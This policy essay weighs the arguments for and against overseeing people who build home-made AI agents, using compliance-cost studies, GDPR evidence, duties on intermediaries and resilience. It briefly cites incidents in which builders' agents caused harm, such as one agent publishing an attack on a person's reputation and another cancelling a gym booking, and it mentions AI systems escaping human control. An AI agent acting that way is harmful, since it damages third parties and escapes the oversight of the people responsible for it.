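All this is weak evidence about well-meaning builders. Attackers intend harm, so the number of attacks depends mainly on how many people want to commit them and how much money and effort they take. The number of accidents depends on how careful builders are and what they let their agents do, so attacks can rise while accidents fall. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. That suggests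 existing attackers will do more, and gives no reason to think hobbyists have become more dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't help to estimate *p* either, since the agents belonged to a frontier lab.

The attacks matter to builders in two other ways. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If the bookkeeper leaves her assistant open to the internet, a stranger is more likely to find it than in 2025, even though she is no more careless. The frameworks also show that software written for defence can help attackers. It is unclear whether releasing them did more harm than good, because defenders use such tools too, but the unilateralist's curse can apply to this kind of decision.

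Nobody has measured a rise in accidents among well-meaning builders, and each builder's risk of causing one may even be falling as models get better at recognising hostile instructions and frameworks get safer settings. But the overall danger grows unless that risk falls as fast as the number of builders rises. For example, if the number of builders grew from 10,000 to 100,000 while each one's yearly risk of causing a serious accident fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, the yearly chance of at least one such accident would rise from about 10% to 39%. Both trends are unknown, so the premise is only plausible for accidents, though it is well supported for attacks on carelessly protected agents.

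### Which forms of oversight the premises support

| If this is true | It supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Many builders make an accident likely | Cheap measures that reach nearly everyone, such as safer defaults and quick repairs to shared frameworks | A costly review of every ordinary agent |
| The most optimistic person decides for everybody | Private expert review before someone publishes a dangerous design | Rules for people whose agents affect only a few others |
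| Builders don't bear the full cost of harm | Liability, insurance, and approval for actions that affect other people | Relying on training alone |
| Habits form early | Norms, default settings and incident reports that are easy to revise | A large permanent licensing system |
| The danger is growing | Faster security repairs and warnings to owners of exposed agents | Treating hobbyists as likely attackers |

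The premise about external costs gives some support to registration, because a victim who can trace the builder is more likely to get compensation. The calculation about many builders gives it little support, since listing builders' names doesn't make their agents safer.

Supporters of a general licence for builders would also have to show that incompetent builders cause much of the harm, that an exam can identify them, and that people who fail it can't download a framework and build agents anyway.

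None of these measures would do much to stop determined attackers, who are mainly for model providers, the police and the owners of the targeted systems to deal with. Rules aimed only at builders would also not cover operators who give a finished agent too much access.

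## The argument against early oversight

People can accept that home-built agents are risky and still oppose overseeing their builders now. They may think that oversight would reach the wrong people, burden small builders too heavily, or discourage useful work, or that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

### Careful builders comply and dangerous ones do not

A rule changes only the behaviour of people who follow it. Builders who fill in a disclosure form or take a course are probably more careful than average, while attackers and the most reckless builders do neither. In that case the rule mostly reduces a risk that was already small.

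Suppose that 90% of builders comply with a new rule and that they account for 20% of the total risk. If complying halves their risk, a total of 100 falls to 90:

(20 ÷ 2) + 80 = 90

Nine in ten builders have changed how they work, but total risk has fallen by only 10%. Cutting the risk from the remaining tenth of builders by one eighth would lower total risk by the same amount.

The example assumes a very large difference in risk between the two groups. If the 10% of builders who don't comply carry 80% of the risk, each of them is on average 36 times as dangerous as a builder who complies. The next table keeps compliance at 90% and changes only that difference.

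| Risk from each builder who ignores the rule, compared with one who complies | Share of total risk carried by those who comply | Fall in total risk if they halve theirs |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | 45% |
| 4 times | 69% | 35% |
| 9 times | 50% | 25% |
| 36 times | 20% | 10% |

Nobody has measured this difference among people who build agents. A factor of 36 or more is believable for attackers, who intend harm, but it seems high for people who are careless. Two of the three operators in the known accidents, Andrew Bird and Chris Boyd, talked openly about what their agents had done, so they might well have followed a simple rule. MJ Rathbun's operator hid from the start and probably would not have followed one.

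Counting attacks and accidents together also makes the rule look weaker than it is. Suppose 70 of the 80 points of risk outside the rule come from attackers and 10 from careless builders who ignore it. Accidents then account for 30 points in all. The rule removes 10 of those, a third of the accident risk, but does nothing about attacks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the related objection that restrictions on AI companies burden the people who make a tool instead of the people who misuse it. This objection applies to a builder who publishes a general-purpose harness, but not to one whose own careless agent leaks a client's letters.

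The argument is therefore strong against measures that rely on builders to come forward and that supporters justify by citing the threat from attackers. It is much weaker against safer default settings, which also protect people who have never heard of the rule.

### Fixed costs weigh most on small builders

A two-person company needs about as much time to read a law or write a risk assessment as a company of two thousand. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, Wu and Liu (2023) simulate the effect of raising fixed compliance costs from $200,000 to $600,000 a year for a startup and for a company ten times its size.

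| | Startup | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 million | $20 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue | Rises from 10% to 30% | Rises from 1% to 3% |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | Falls from 13% to −7% | Falls from 22% to 20% |

This shows how the mechanism works but not how often it happens, because Wu and Liu chose the figures themselves.

The most dramatic real compliance cost is less relevant than it looks. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a January commentary by two advisers at the law firm Dentons, said that the startup PerceptIn had budgeted $10,000 for complying with American AI rules, paid over $344,000 per project and later closed. The $344,000 comes from a paper by Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, and none of the paper's three cases is American.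 The $10,000 budget was for a project in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000, and the other two cases were in China and Japan. PerceptIn also ran driverless vehicles, which can kill people. Wu and Liu themselves blamed the lack of standard rules and proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the European AI Act vary widely. Wu and Liu cite an official study that put the yearly cost at €29,277 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. They consider this too low. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither figure applies to the bookkeeper or the engineer, who have few or no duties under the Act.

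The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for its 2025 privacy and cybersecurity rules shows the imbalance more clearly. The agency estimates that, after the initial costs, a small business would pay $16,377 a year and a typical business $20,431. A small business would thus pay 80% as much as a typical one, no matter how much less it earns. If a rule like this applied to the two friends and they took in $200,000 a year, it would cost them 8% of their revenue. The agency also forecasts benefits of $282 billion over ten years against costs of $4.8 billion, but most of those benefits depend on large reductions in cybercrime in the 2030s.

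The best evidence of a law's actual effects concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies with more and less business in Europe before and after the law took effect in 2018. It found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1% but did not reduce their sales, and that smaller companies bore most of the burden. A 2022 version estimated that profits fell by 8% across all affected companies and by almost twice that at small technology companies. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions found that small companies suffered more.

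*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding by Demirer and others that companies stored 26% less data after the GDPR, while their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%. The paper also concludes that the law left markets more concentrated, to the benefit of large companies. If the market for agents became more concentrated, a handful of companies would decide what everybody's agent may do, and a flaw in one company's product would affect more people at once.

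### Who makes the argument about costs

Some of the people who warn about these costs have no money at stake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a California bill that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Writing for the group in *California’s A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) warned that the bill could crush startups and entrench a monopoly of large tech companies. A year later, Mullin (2026) called compliance "practically impossible". The bill applies to people who train models, so it would not affect someone who only writes a harness.

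Open-source developers had a similar complaint about a 2025 California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers maintain some of these systems, which may have no user accounts in which to record an age. Slater (2026) recounts in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that developers warned small projects might have to stop serving Californians. Legislators then revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, change and pass it on.

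Investors make the same case and would profit from winning it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls startups and open-source developers "Little Tech". It argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that they have the fewest ways to avoid the burden of state laws, because they can't easily withdraw from a state or pass the cost on to customers. The firm's founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports AI-friendly candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

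Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backs the fund. A lab's president would be unlikely to pay to prevent regulation if frontier labs expected it to protect them from small competitors. The argument about fixed costs could still hold, since a rule can hurt both the labs and their small competitors but hurt the small competitors more. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, says that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. The same lack of data weakens the firm's own claim that the costs are disproportionate.

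### Whether lighter duties for small builders solve the problem

Governments can reduce the fixed costs of compliance without dropping any rules. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists the help that the AI Act promises small companies, including training, standard forms, a channel for questions and priority access to supervised test environments. The Digital Omnibus proposal extended simpler quality-management paperwork from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Automated compliance checkers also let a developer describe a system and receive a list of duties. However, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found no earlier research on what these tools provide, so a hobbyist who relies on one takes a risk.

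Another remedy is to exempt small firms altogether, which Demirer suggested to MIT Sloan after studying the GDPR. This suits data protection fairly well, because a small firm usually holds data on fewer people, but it suits agents less well, because one person can write a harness that is more dangerous than anything a large company sells. California's exemption for open-source licences would have the same weakness if a government copied it for agents, because it would exempt a free harness for breaking into computers as well as the retired engineer's sports club software.

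Slater proposes a better principle, to match duties to what a person knows and controls. The engineer can choose safe default settings and fix reported flaws. He cannot know what 300 clubs do with his code, so he could not fulfil a duty to monitor them. The bookkeeper controls her own assistant completely and can reasonably answer for it.

The argument about costs is therefore a strong objection to licences, yearly audits and duties that take a lawyer to understand, but it carries little weight against a free course or a one-page disclosure that takes an hour or two.

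### Independent builders produce things that everyone can use

If a new duty makes independent builders stop, the public loses more than the builders do, because some of what they make benefits people who never pay for it. Starace worked without an institution and published the code and settings behind the comparison of harnesses, so other people can check the results. People outside large companies also find security flaws, and a free rival to a commercial agent gives the bookkeeper an alternative if her provider raises its prices.

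History offers some support for this argument. As Kapoor and Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the American government once opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide. It probably did help some of them, but it also became the basis of online banking and shopping. Free programs that search software for flaws could also have helped attackers, but they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better.

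These well-known successes may not be typical, and the benefits come from a minority of builders. Most home-built assistants produce no research and compete with nobody, and many security reports from outsiders are invalid. The argument applies better to particular activities than to everyone who builds an agent.

One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from penalties as long as they meet certain conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan list safe harbours for safety research among the measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, though the American federal government has not acted on them. Whether an exemption would help independent researchers depends on how it defines research:

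- An exemption for universities and laboratories would leave out Starace and most other independent researchers.
- An exemption for anyone who claims a research purpose would have covered MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a social experiment.
- An exemption based on conduct could cover anyone who tests on dummy accounts or with the system owner's permission, keeps a log and reports flaws privately.

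The exemption based on conduct works best. A student could attack a copy of the bookkeeper's assistant on her own laptop, but could not send hostile emails to the bookkeeper's real mailbox without asking. Research within these limits endangers almost nobody, so exempting it would reduce safety very little.

The research exemption would not protect everything of value. The engineer's agent for sports clubs and a cheap competitor to a commercial product are both useful, but neither is research. For projects like these, keeping ordinary duties light matters more than the exemption. Even with the exemption, an author with a dangerous design would still need a private review before publishing it.

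### Duties on the companies that builders rely on

Instead of finding thousands or millions of builders, a government could place duties on the much smaller number of companies whose services they use.

| Company | What it can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of crime, close accounts | Agents that run on downloaded models |
| Hosting company | Remove malicious code, warn owners of exposed agents, switch off a rented server | Agents on home computers, and copies of the code elsewhere |
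| Plug-in marketplace | Scan plug-ins, withdraw bad ones, warn people who installed them | Plug-ins that people share privately, and the builder's own harness |

These measures avoid some of the problems with overseeing builders directly. The bookkeeper would benefit from a better scanner or a warning about an open connection without filling in a form, and would pay only through prices.

A model provider cannot judge every action, though. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the provider knows its model best but not the contracts, approvals and local rules that make a particular action acceptable. Wang works for a company and promotes his own system for recording agents' actions, but the gym case supports this argument. A request to cancel a booking looks ordinary to a provider that cannot tell whose booking it is. Wang still accepts strong provider controls on the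 most capable models.

Downloadable models limit oversight more severely. If a provider closes an attacker's account, he can download an open-weight model and run it at home with his own harness and no plug-ins, where none of the companies in the table would see what he does. Safeguards built into the model would not necessarily stop him either, because, according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, nobody has to include them and people can sometimes remove them cheaply. His model would be only a few months behind the provider's.

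The bookkeeper is unlikely to go to this trouble, because renting is easier. Like rules for builders, duties on intermediaries would therefore reach many careless builders but only the less determined attackers.

Duties on providers also conflict with the argument about concentration. A provider that must look for misuse has to examine more of its customers' traffic, including the bookkeeper's letters from clients, and gains more power to decide who may build what. Someone who opposes oversight because it strengthens large companies cannot easily propose that the same companies supervise everyone else. Duties that leave providers little discretion, such as scanning plug-ins or warning owners, mostly avoid this problem. If providers had to close suspicious accounts, customers would need a way to appeal.

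### Strengthening the targets

Another alternative is to make banks, hospitals, websites and other likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover, whoever attacks them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for this approach, partly because controlling how AI spreads becomes less practical as more people develop it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a new research organisation to work on that quadrant. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, no defence can depend on keeping such models away from dangerous people. They therefore want a range of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected.

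In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They note that when malicious programs began to spread across the internet, the main response was for companies to improve their software, distribute repairs faster and pay people who reported flaws, not to restrict access to computers. They propose similar work for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which often cannot afford to test their own defences.

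The approach has a practical advantage for home-built agents because it works without anyone knowing who built them. If the gym's software had checked who was cancelling, the stranger would have kept the place on the waitlist, whether the request came from Bird's agent, an attacker or anyone else. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the recent attacks it had seen.

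In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that an ability is very expensive when it first appears in a frontier model, but that the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. Trying to prevent its spread permanently would require controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anybody with a large garden.

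Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of water and power companies, build new defensive tools and plan for recovery. She also supports some restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a limited time.

### What resilience leaves out

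A new harness can shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose a frontier model learns to find a certain kind of flaw in January and open-weight models are due to catch up in July, which gives defenders six months. If somebody publishes a harness in March that lets existing open-weight models find such flaws, defenders have only two months. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Her argument for preparation therefore gives some support to privately reviewing the few harnesses that could have this effect.

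She also limits the argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Accidents with home-built agents fall somewhere between misuse and loss of control. Better defences limit some of these accidents, such as an unwanted cancellation, but do little for Scott Shambaugh, who faced a published attack on his reputation, or for clients whose bookkeeper gives an agent their letters.

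It is also unclear who would pay for resilience. Simons and colleagues mention the objection that talk of resilience shifts responsibility onto the people who have to live with a technology. They also cite a warning that individual organisations invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. A small gym-software company may never recover what it spends protecting its customers from other people's agents.

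Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the work needs laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. They also admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites for a while. A plan that depends on years of competent government is not obviously easier to carry out than a modest rule for builders. The two can also go together, since a bank can check agents' permissions while a course teaches builders to set them.

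### Objections to any oversight and to heavy or early oversight

The only objection that rules out all oversight is the principle that people who have harmed nobody should not have to explain to an authority what they make at home. This is persuasive for an agent that sorts its owner's photographs. It is less persuasive for one that handles other people's money or letters, because the builder may already have obligations to those people, as a bookkeeper does to her clients.

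The four practical arguments depend on which measure a government chooses.

| Objection | Voluntary training and disclosure | Compulsory register | Licence or review before release | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous builders won't comply | Makes them less useful, because careful people volunteer first | Strong | Strong, unless somebody can stop unlicensed agents | Evidence that builders who would comply cause most accidents |
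| Fixed costs favour large companies | Hardly applies | Weak if registering takes minutes | Strong | Harm serious enough to justify the cost |
| The public loses useful work | Hardly applies | Weak, except for people who need anonymity | Strong | Evidence that builders carry on under similar rules |
| Other measures do more | Applies only if they compete for the same money | Moderate | Strong | Serious harm despite good defences |

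The objection that oversight is premature is different from the objection that it is too heavy. If nobody knows how often agents cause harm, a government cannot tell whether a $4,000 review is worth its cost, and Collingridge's warning about how little early regulators know applies. Better evidence could resolve the first objection, but it would not make a uniform licence any cheaper for a builder who earns nothing.

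Opponents may also suspect that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want exceptional powers over AI companies to state where they would stop, since demands may otherwise grow with each new model. Supporters of a voluntary register for builders could likewise state what evidence would justify making it compulsory, name the agents it would never cover, and set a date on which it closes unless somebody shows that it has helped.
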